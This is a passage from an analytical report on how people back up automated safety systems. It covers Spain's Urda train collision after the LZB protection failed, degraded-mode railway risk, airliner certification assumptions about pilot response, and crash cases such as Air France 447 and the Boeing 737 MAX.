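Transport minister Óscar Puente blamed the controller's "erroneous" and "inexplicable" decision to restart one train while another was standing ahead and a signal was at red. Puente resigned on 3 November.

The unions object that he was blaming a worker for the condition of the railway. Raquel Ayllón of the controllers' union SCF told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the workload is regularly too much for existing staff to handle safely. The drivers' union SEMAF complains that LZB, a system about thirty years old that Spain is phasing out, has repeatedly gone offline. Drivers had also reported faulty signalling at the same place the day before the collision, according to a report that González links to. Bustos (2026) traces staff complaints about understaffing and overload to 2017 in *Lo inexplicable del accidente de Urda*.

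These accounts are compatible. A controller can give a wrong order because too many trains need attention at once, and a reliable LZB would have made the order unnecessary. But the unions' complaints do not yet explain this collision. Long-term understaffing would matter much more if the control centre was short of people that morning or messages from the six trains were piling up. The minister's word "inexplicable" is harder to defend, because Spain's investigators had already described how such a mistake could happen.

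Beyond the order, AITAT is examining five safety barriers and a possible chain of faults and instructions, according to Diario de Navarra's *La investigación pone el foco en los fallos de 5 barreras* (2026). In its first note, AITAT also says it will examine the LZB failures and the organisational conditions in which people were working.

### The earlier warnings

Spain's rail accident commission, CIAF, investigated a similar incident in the province of Cuenca before AITAT took over its work. In 2024 it warned that the controllers' check was "susceptible de fallar" (liable to fail) and asked for technical measures to reduce the risk, according to El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026). Diario de Navarra's *Expertos ferroviarios avisaron del riesgo de choque por fallo humano* (2026) dates the warning to 2025 and reports that CIAF had identified a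 visual check as the only barrier.

CIAF was concerned that a person can make mistakes when a manual check replaces an automated one. *La Comisión de Investigación de Accidentes Ferroviarios pide medidas técnicas* (Zahinos González, 2026) lists CIAF's proposed remedies as stronger protocols, better signals and Level 2 of ERTMS, the European train control system, which sends movement authorities to trains by radio. Replacing LZB with ERTMS would probably make failures less frequent on an ageing line, but ERTMS can fail too, and SEMAF wants its new rule to cover both systems.

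After Adamuz, the national rail safety agency raised communication failures between controllers and drivers. Its recommendations included running on sight in emergencies and making sure that sections were clear of trains, El Español reports. Following either recommendation on 28 October would probably have prevented the collision or made it far less severe.

CIAF then asked the infrastructure manager, Adif, to revise its protocols in July, but without success, according to Diario de Navarra's *La CIAF exigió sin éxito a Adif en julio que revisara* (2026). CIAF warned that protection against certain collisions depended "completely" on the human factor. Washington's metro had also failed to make full use of the warning from the near-collisions at Rosslyn.

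### Slower trains

Renfe changed its instructions within days. RTVE's *Renfe envía una consigna obligatoria a sus maquinistas para limitar la velocidad* (2026) reports that drivers must now keep to 40 km/h if LZB fails. Permission to restart does not authorise them to pass any signal. El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla con un protocolo* (2026) reports that the track section must also be empty. The opposition People's Party complained that the change came five days late and amounted to an admission that the old protocol was wrong.

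Renfe's instruction applies only to its own drivers. Iryo therefore asked the safety agency to study a 40 km/h limit for any train that loses LZB and continues under lineside signals. SEMAF asked the agency to forbid normal running whenever more than one train might be in the same section.

AITAT made its own recommendation on 7 November without waiting for its final report. It proposed three provisional measures because some risks had to be managed immediately, according to Bachiller (2026), in *La investigación del accidente de Urda recomienda tres medidas provisionales*. One was running on sight, in which drivers go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see is clear. AITAT wants this to continue until the railway has revised its protocols, as RTVE's *El organismo independiente que investiga el accidente de tren en Urda* (2026) reports. laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar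 la marcha a la vista* (2026) describes running on sight as a measure for high-speed lines in general.

The old rule seems to have required restricted speed only when two trains shared a section, so a controller who misjudged where the trains were could authorise normal running. If every driver slows down whenever LZB fails, the same misjudgement does much less harm. The driver can also see the track ahead without relying on the control centre, but at 200 km/h this is nearly useless as a safeguard because the stopping distance is too long.

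Low speed would also have given the control centre much more time to notice its mistake. At 40 km/h, AVE 2080 would have taken nearly 40 minutes to cover the 25 km to the Iryo, instead of about ten. An impact at 40 km/h also involves one twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 200 km/h.

The limit causes delays. Crossing the 63 km at 40 km/h takes about an hour and a half, compared with 19 minutes at 200 km/h. If LZB fails as often as the unions say, managers will come under pressure to relax the rule or find quick ways round it. One sensible compromise would be for trains to go slowly only as far as the next signal, then return to normal speed once the signalling has shown that the following section is empty. A driver can also forget the limit, because it is still an instruction.

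### When one train leaves the automatic system

On a driverless metro, one train can be in degraded mode while others still run automatically. On 24 May 2021, a staff member on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line was driving an empty train by hand after a fault. The train collided head-on in a tunnel with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers, and most of those on board were injured. Malaysia's transport ministry concluded that the driver had set off in the wrong direction.

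At Urda all the trains lost their usual protection, while at Kelana Jaya most of the line was still running automatically. That made the manual train more dangerous in one respect, because the automatic train had no driver who might have seen it coming and braked. The automatic train's passengers depended on the manual train's driver and the control room to do a job that computers normally do on that line.

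A driverless line therefore still needs people who can drive, and they get little practice because the automation is reliable. The operator can reduce the danger by holding every other train well clear until the manually driven train has reached a siding. This stops the service for longer, but a driver who goes the wrong way will be on empty track.

Machines can also act as a backup for people. In June 2026, one train passed a red signal at Khandallah in New Zealand and another did so at Bedford in England, and neither had working technical protection to stop it afterwards. At Urda, people took over from a machine and one of them apparently made a mistake. In both situations, a single error can put a train in danger when only one barrier is working.

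### Why degraded mode is so risky

Under normal conditions, a wrong instruction to a driver is usually harmless because ATP brakes the train before it reaches another. In degraded mode, the same mistake can kill people, and staff are more likely to make it because they are using procedures they seldom need while passengers are stranded and several drivers are asking for instructions at once. At Urda, the control centre authorised AVE 2080 to restart only five minutes after LZB failed.

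To see how these effects combine, suppose people on a hypothetical railway make a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 train movements, and ATP misses one in 10,000 of those errors. Suppose also that one movement in 1,000 runs without ATP, and that the error rate during these movements rises to one in 100. The table shows the results over ten million movements.

| | Movements | Dangerous errors | Errors that nothing catches |
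|---|---|---|---|
| With ATP | 9,990,000 | 9,990 | About 1 |
| Without ATP | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Degraded running makes up 0.1% of the traffic but produces about 99% of the uncaught errors, mostly because automatic train protection (ATP) is not there to catch mistakes. Even if people made no more mistakes than usual without ATP, there would be ten uncaught errors in degraded mode for every one in normal running. Better training could reduce the uncaught errors in degraded mode from 100 towards ten, but it could not make the two modes equally safe.

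The real numbers will differ, and many uncaught errors cause no collision because no other train is nearby. But Washington's record of trains passing red signals fits the pattern in one respect. Most of the main-line cases happened when the trains would not have been under automatic operation.

The example also shows which improvements would prevent the most errors. Over ten million movements, doubling the reliability with which ATP catches errors would prevent about half an error. Halving the time the railway runs without ATP would prevent 50, and so would drivers catching half of the wrong instructions they receive.

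A railway that counts only the failures in which ATP lets a train go too far can easily miss the risk that passengers face when trains start moving again after an outage. When LZB failed on 28 October, the trains stopped, so by the usual definition the system had failed safely. If engineers record such outages only as delays, they leave out that risk.

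## What are airline pilots still a backup for?

A train can stop when a system fails, but an airliner has to keep flying, so anything that replaces the failed system must already be on board. For most equipment, the replacement is a second or third copy. The two pilots are the backup when there is no copy, when one cause disables every copy, or when the computers are working correctly but have wrong information.

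### One flight, task by task

Before departure, one pilot loads the route, the aircraft's weight and the expected runway into the flight management computer, or accepts a plan the airline sent by data link. The computer then calculates a path and speeds for the whole trip. It will follow a wrong entry just as precisely, so the other pilot checks the entries.

A pilot flies the take-off by hand, usually with the autothrottle setting the engine power. Soon afterwards the crew switches on the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces. From then until the approach, the flight management computer supplies the path, the autopilot steers along it and the autothrottle holds the speed. The pilots choose the mode, which determines the target each system follows. In one mode the aircraft follows the stored route, and in another it holds a heading a pilot has set. All these systems use conventional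 software, with no machine learning.

Controllers often change the runway, offer a short cut or ask for a different speed during a flight, and the pilots then reprogram the flight computer or switch to a simpler mode. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of American regulators, airlines, pilots and manufacturers that studied flight-path automation, reported that only one flight in ten goes as originally programmed. That figure is rough, since the group attributes it to observers' data in one place and to a single airline in another. One airline described a type of computer that could not handle an ordinary instruction to reach a certain altitude by a certain point. Pilots could type in the instruction and it would look right, but the computer's guidance would be wrong.

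Many newer airliners also have flight envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within its safe range of speed, angle and load. It works even when a pilot is flying by hand, so the software backs up the pilot. PARC/CAST says the protection helped on US Airways flight 1549, which came down in the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines. The protection can also fail, and in some of the accidents the group reviewed, pilots kept relying on it when it was no longer available.

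Pilots land most flights manually. Automatic landing systems have been common on airliners since the 1970s, but they work only on suitably equipped runways. Crews need them mainly in very poor visibility and otherwise prefer to land by hand.

### Landing with a fault on board

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. Its rules cover the whole automatic landing system, including sensors, computers, actuators and power supplies. How much the pilots must do after a fault depends on how many working copies of that system are left.

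The simpler kind of system, called fail-passive, disconnects after a fault and does not finish the landing. *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, an extract from an Airbus operating manual, specifies that the fault must cause no significant change in trim, flight path or attitude. According to EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability*, a typical arrangement is two autopilots with an automatic comparison between them. If they disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which one is wrong, so neither can safely continue. A pilot must then land by hand or go around (abandon the landing and climb away).

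A fail-operational system can complete the approach and landing after a fault. It needs enough redundancy to identify the faulty part and continue without it, such as a third autopilot or two that each check themselves. This matters most below the alert height, a height above the runway fixed when the system is approved. If a fault appears above that height, the crew has time to go around, but below it the remaining equipment lands the aircraft. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute would reach the ground from 100 feet in about nine seconds, and in thick fog the pilots might see very little of the runway in that time.

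After the first fault, a fail-operational system becomes fail-passive, so a second fault would leave the pilots to handle the landing. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) therefore requires the chance of losing the whole system below alert height to be extremely remote. It also calls for manufacturers to ensure that the redundant parts cannot all disconnect together.

Redundancy protects much better against independent faults than against a fault that affects all the redundant parts at once. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, an event that British investigators called unprecedented. The crew could not restore power, but they kept the aircraft level and under control until it hit the ground short of the runway, and everyone on board survived.

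False satellite-navigation signals are another shared fault, because they can reach every receiver on the aircraft at once. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), received 193% more reports of such spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. A crew has to suspect the display first, but can then catch the error by comparing the displayed position with the one from the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement without any outside signal.

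### How certification counts the crew

The main American rule on aircraft systems (reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations) sets stricter limits for failures with worse results. The training firm Sassofia (2023) gives the usual definition of the worst class, catastrophic failures, as those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The table adds the figures engineers normally use for each class.

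| Class | Effect | Required likelihood | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | One in a billion |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be reliable, or serious injury or death for a few people | Extremely remote | One in 10 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew and a smaller safety margin | Remote | One in 100,000 |

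The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of that risk. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

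Engineers take the pilots' expected response into account when they classify a failure. If a fault would crash the aircraft unless someone reacted, but a trained pilot could recognise it from a clear warning and turn the faulty system off, engineers may assume that the crew will do so and class the fault as major. They then have to show only that it happens less than once in 100,000 hours. If real crews mishandled one case in a hundred, a fault at that limit would cause a crash every ten million hours, a hundred times as often as the catastrophic limit allows.

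Engineers estimate the probability of operator failure in process plants, but aircraft certification generally doesn't require this for pilots. Once engineers have justified relying on a pilot's response, they therefore treat it as certain in their calculations. An assumption of this kind was at issue in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Regulators also rely on crews to make up for less precise equipment. In one example from PARC/CAST, pilots check on a map before the take-off run that the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of where the navigation system places it. This check can replace equipment that corrects the position automatically. Some holding patterns stored in navigation databases are also wrong, and pilots are supposed to catch the errors by checking a chart, but the chart they need may not be the one they are using.

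If nobody foresaw a failure, it has not been classified and pilots have no checklist for it. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suffered a sudden upset north-west of Perth because a software error let its flight computers use an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The manuals had no specific instructions for this, so the crew had to work out a response themselves. People in the industry told PARC/CAST that such cases may be getting more common, partly because modern systems are so interconnected that manufacturers cannot test every combination of failures. The need to handle unforeseen failures is probably the best reason for keeping a person in the cockpit, and it is also the hardest to include in a certification calculation.

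### The second pilot as a check

One pilot flies and the other monitors, and they swap roles between flights. The monitoring pilot reads back settings, calls out deviations and checks what the other pilot has typed. The monitoring pilot can also take the controls, so the cross-check can both catch an error and correct it.

The best evidence on how well it works comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Crews caught and dealt with 52% of their mistakes with automation before they led to anything else, according to PARC/CAST. Another error or an undesired aircraft state, such as a departure from the planned path, accompanied 37% of the mistakes.

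Pilots let through nearly half of the errors that reach them, compared with the one-in-ten failure rate that Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives as typical for a plant operator. The comparison is harsh on pilots because plant operators often have an alarm to prompt them, while a mistyped waypoint may trigger no warning. Observers may also miss errors that a pilot corrects at once, which would make the pilots' measured failure rate too high.

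Crews failed to cross-check in almost 60% of the accidents that the group reviewed, more than twice the share on the observed flights. Hindsight may explain part of that gap, since investigators look hard for missed checks after an accident. The observed flights suggest that missed checks are common and usually harmless. Observers sometimes rated crews "outstanding" at managing automation just for following the standard procedures, which PARC/CAST took as a sign that less than full compliance may be the norm.

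The two pilots' mistakes can also have the same cause. One airline described two departure routes that looked almost the same on the display. Pilots were tempted to load the wrong one and then to overlook the waypoint names when checking it, because the tracks and distances looked right. Sending centrally prepared data straight to the aircraft saves typing and prevents many errors, but airlines worried that pilots who no longer calculate the figures become worse at sensing when one is wrong. If the monitoring pilot only compares the computer's data with a printout from the same source, neither pilot will catch an error in that source.

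Training in monitoring and cross-checking has lagged behind their importance. In a Boeing survey of airline pilots that PARC/CAST cites, 99% thought these skills were important, but only 47% said their recurrent training explicitly covered detecting and managing errors. Proposals to fly with one pilot would have to replace cross-checking between pilots. This check has a modest catch rate, but it is still needed because it works on errors that the computers accept as valid.

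### How often do pilots step in?

The working group used several kinds of record because each leaves out different things. It had audit data from 9,155 flights worldwide, 734 incident reports from pilots and controllers, and official reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. It also interviewed eleven airlines or other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. The incident reports are voluntary, and the group chose the accidents for their relevance to flight-path automation, so neither set can show how often anything happens across all flights.

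Aircraft malfunctions appeared in the three main sets as follows:

| Type of record | Share with an aircraft malfunction |
|---|---|
| Normal flights | 20% |
| Accidents | 15% |
| Major incidents | More than 50% |

Malfunctions were thus no more common in these accidents than on ordinary flights. Either most malfunctions are harmless or crews handle the dangerous ones very well, and the percentages don't show which. Observers and investigators also used different standards, since an observer could record a malfunction that investigators would leave out of an accident report as irrelevant.

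The major incidents are better evidence of rescues. At least 11 of them involved malfunctions, and PARC/CAST describes these as cases in which the pilots successfully dealt with the risk. Malfunctions played a part in about four accidents, so there would be nearly three documented rescues for every failure. The true ratio could be much higher, because a crew that handles a dangerous fault smoothly may never attract an investigation.

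Pilots also respond to problems other than equipment faults, such as bad weather, which was a threat on almost 60% of the observed flights. To find out what crews do on days like these, when nothing goes badly wrong, NASA researchers interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers and searched recorded flight data for the strategies they described (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*). The interviewees said people seldom report this work because they regard adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job.

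One analysis used 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent. The researchers used machine learning to look for earlier signs that a flight would be too fast. They then examined flights that had shown those signs but reached 1,000 feet at a normal speed. In one, the pilot had reset the target speed early, and in another the pilot had slowed the descent. This method is promising because it compares flights that recovered with flights in similar trouble that did not. But excess speed at 1,000 feet is much less serious than an accident, and the researchers needed more context to understand why the pilots acted as they did.

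Deviations from the plan are a poor substitute for that kind of evidence. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4% fully kept to the published arrival route and altitudes. Some crews were probably avoiding storms, and others were probably taking a shortcut a controller had given them. It would be equally misleading to count every deviation as a human contribution to safety or as an error.

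### 157,000 successes for every accident?

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the North American pilots' union ALPA, gives a much-quoted estimate of more than 157,000 pilot interventions for every accident involving human error, far more than three rescues per failure. The British pilots' union BALPA has attributed the same figure to a NASA study.

The calculation comes from *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a set of slides by the NASA psychologist Holbrook (2019), who called it "a thought experiment". It starts from 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, of which 388 ended in accidents. An older review had found human error to be a factor in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, and applying the 80% figure gives 310 accidents involving human error. For the successes, Holbrook counted the 20% of normal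 flights that had malfunctions and credited all of them to the crew.

| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to people | 48.8 million | 310 |
| Not attributed to people | 195.2 million | 78 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives a ratio of about 157,000. Holbrook used the table to argue, reasonably, that a safety system limited to studying the 310 will reveal little about what people do the rest of the time. But the ratio does not measure how many accidents pilots prevent.

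The problem starts with the 20% figure, which is based on malfunctions that observers had recorded as threats. PARC/CAST defines threats as things that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margin, but the slides describe flights on which pilots "intervene to manage" a malfunction. A malfunction can be as minor as a failed display with a working spare beside it, yet presenting the result as a ratio of interventions to accidents makes it easy to read each intervention as an accident prevented.

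The number of accidents prevented depends on what share of the malfunctions would have caused one if the crew had done nothing. Nobody has measured that share. The table shows how much it affects the number of accidents prevented.

| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented per human-error accident |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
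| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 49 | 0.16 |

The first row is absurd because it implies that a fifth of all flights would crash if the pilots didn't save them. The other rows are all conceivable, and range from pilots preventing far more accidents than people cause to preventing far fewer.

Unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise badly set up to land, show how rarely a recorded threat leads to harm. Crews are usually supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, but those in the audits did so 3% of the time. The other 97% of these approaches ended in safe landings, though about a tenth of all the approaches exceeded some limit, such as landing slightly long. If most malfunctions lead to harm as rarely, the true number of rescues is a tiny fraction of 48.8 million.

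The 80% figure is also doubtful. Scientific American reports on a study that attributed 180 of 558 American airline mishaps, about a third, to pilot error. The two figures measure different things, because the 80% is for human error, which also includes mistakes by mechanics and controllers. If a third is closer to the truth for pilots, the 310 accidents fall to about 125 and the ratio rises to 390,000. A lower error rate does reflect well on pilots, but the ratio gains 233,000 "successes" per accident without any new evidence that a pilot rescued a flight.

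Besides counting many trivial events, the estimate leaves out some important successes that involve no equipment failure, such as avoiding a storm, refusing a bad clearance or catching the other pilot's mistake. Accidents are recorded far more thoroughly than rescues, and multiplying percentages cannot make up for the missing records. For a better estimate, investigators would need to replay a sample of serious malfunctions in a simulator without the crew's response and count how many end in a crash.

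### The accident rate

Airlines had 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA. That is 1.32 per million flights, lower than 1.42 in 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average of 1.27. Eight of the accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Two of them, Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths.

The total includes accidents in which nobody was hurt. IATA counts major structural damage if it costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005. Fatal accidents are therefore easier to compare over time. They fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

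If the average flight lasts two hours, the recent rate is about one fatal accident in 11 million flight hours. That is close to the one in ten million that regulators originally allowed for system failures alone. Many fatal accidents have other causes, so aircraft systems, with pilots' help, probably cause fewer than regulators allowed. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail scrapes, landing gear trouble, running off the runway and damage on the ground. Most of these happen during take-off, landing or ground handling, where people still do much of the work by hand.

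Automating those tasks would not necessarily remove the accidents, and the rarity of accidents does not show that removing a pilot would be safe. The accident rate reflects the combined performance of aircraft, crews, controllers and airports. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident per ten million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics. By then airlines will have changed thousands of other things. A change that made flying more dangerous could go undetected for just as long.

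## What happens when flight automation hands control back to the crew?

Accident investigators can check whether pilots respond to failures as was assumed when the aircraft was certified, because flight recorders log the warnings and the pilots' control inputs second by second. Seven well-known cases from 2008 to 2025 each tested an assumption about what a crew will or can do. The automation in all seven was conventional software.

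Only one case was a simple handover, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly. In others, software acted on false data or stopped controlling the speed without anyone in the cockpit noticing. In two, engines failed but most of the automation kept working.

### Air France 447: a fault that lasted half a minute

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the computers were no longer getting consistent airspeed readings. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but just over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

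The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so two co-pilots were at the controls. This timeline comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigator.

| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot flying soon pulls the nose up |
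| 0:11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed is correct again, but the climb has cost about 50 knots |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying keeps pulling up |
| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree |
| About 1:40 | The captain returns as the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops |
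| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In BEA's simulation, without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left and its height changed little. The crew therefore mainly needed to keep the wings level and hold a sensible pitch and engine power. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which involved much the same actions.

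Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The BEA could explain why he first pulled back on the stick by surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but it found it harder to explain why he kept doing so.

In normal mode, the A330's flight envelope protection prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the crew lost the autopilot, and at almost the same moment the computers switched to alternate law, a mode without that protection.

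The safety case relied on pilots recognising a stall warning and responding within a few seconds, even though most would hear one only a few times in their careers. This crew heard it continuously for 54 seconds and never mentioned it. Another alarm, for leaving the selected altitude, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The flight directors, bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and then reappeared with an instruction to climb. BEA also thinks the pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking and the noise of the air for signs of flying too fast.

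The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling up, which silenced it. By the time the captain returned, the warning was stopping and starting, and nothing in the cockpit displayed the angle of attack directly.

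Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But that exercise produced none of the error messages they saw over the Atlantic, and they had trained for the memorised drill at low altitude. No message that night indicated that the speeds were unreliable. One message showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the fear of going too fast.

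Other crews had survived the same kind of fault. BEA studied 13 earlier cases on A330s and the similar A340, and the autopilot disconnected in every one. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe flight limits, and altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet unless the crew chose to descend. BEA found no sign that any crew carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews did not identify the problem, and almost all of those that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

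These crews stayed safe by flying steadily until the speed readings returned. Their success hid the weakness in the procedure. The BEA reported that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities thought the procedure had reduced the risk, because no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They worked on replacing the probes and did not examine why crews were not using the procedure.

If Air France 447 is added to the 13 cases, crews lost control in one case out of 14. That is close to HSE's one-in-ten figure for plant operators, but the similarity may be a coincidence. BEA left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because BEA had no report from the crew. On that flight, both pilots pulled up after the probes iced over, and the nose rose to 13 degrees above the horizon before they recovered.

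### The 737 MAX: the response Boeing assumed

Air France 447's pilots had to take over after the automation stopped. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots were already flying by hand when software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) began pushing the nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

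1. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, MCAS checked the angle of attack measured by one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the reading was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. In the accidents, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel.
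4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A sensor stuck at a high reading could keep the cycle going until the pilots used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated unintentionally, pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and immediately use the trim switches to relieve the force. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing therefore classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that the assessment allowed three seconds for a response. The two Lion Air crews that experienced the fault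 each took about eight seconds to respond.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but without simulating the bad sensor reading behind the movement. In flight, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. The real crews therefore had to interpret several symptoms instead of the one main symptom the test pilots faced. MCAS also kept stopping and starting, so it did not look much like the continuous runaway that the procedure was written for.

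#### The crew that saved the aircraft

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered the fault after leaving Denpasar for Jakarta. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the 90-minute flight, with the stick shaker still active.

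In the technical log, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. The switches were back in their normal position, so the engineer in Jakarta could not tell that they had been used. He worked on the reported alerts and released the aircraft.

An automatic alert could have made up for the poor log entry. Boeing's certified design included one for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT concluded that the missing alert contributed to the engineer's failure to find the faulty sensor.

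The aircraft crashed the next morning as Lion Air 610, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it repeatedly with the trim switches, then passed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force on the column eventually reached 46 kg.

The first officer had also taken about four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed after the captain first called for its memorised steps. The checklist probably would not have resolved the problem. It required the crew to compare speeds in a stable, trimmed aircraft, which MCAS made impossible. The speed displays also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist treated speeds as unreliable at a difference of 20 knots.

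#### The crew that found the right switches

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew identified the stabiliser as the problem and appears to have used the cutout switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the control column. About half a minute before impact, they made two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the trim motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

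Investigators disagree about how much responsibility lies with the crew. Flightradar24 reports that Ethiopia's final report focused solely on MCAS as the probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB, in its comments on the final report, argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months earlier. According to Aviation Week, regulators required airlines to pass on instructions but did not require formal training.

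The NTSB may well be right that recovery was possible, but a designer needs to know how often ordinary crews will manage it. Of the three crews in these investigations, only one landed safely, and it had help from a third pilot. If two in three crews failed to recover, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure, would cause a crash every 150,000 hours on average. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that Boeing could not treat recovery as certain.

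The NTSB's own 2019 report supports this view. The agency concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing such assumptions and require manufacturers to recheck them on all other American-certified airliners. In 2002, the FAA and industry had warned in a joint study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

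False stall warnings seem much easier to handle on their own. KNKT reports that Boeing had records of 27 stick-shaker activations during or soon after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. In 26 of them the crew returned, diverted or continued to the destination, and the outcome of the other is unknown. The two crews that crashed in the MAX also had to deal with MCAS, software that kept moving the stabiliser. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, so that one faulty sensor could no longer activate it.

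### Asiana 214: nothing had failed

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). No equipment had broken. The pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed, but it was in a mode that did not.

The aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. The selected altitude of 3,000 feet was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The NTSB explains that this put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)* reports that none of the three pilots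 in the cockpit noticed the change.

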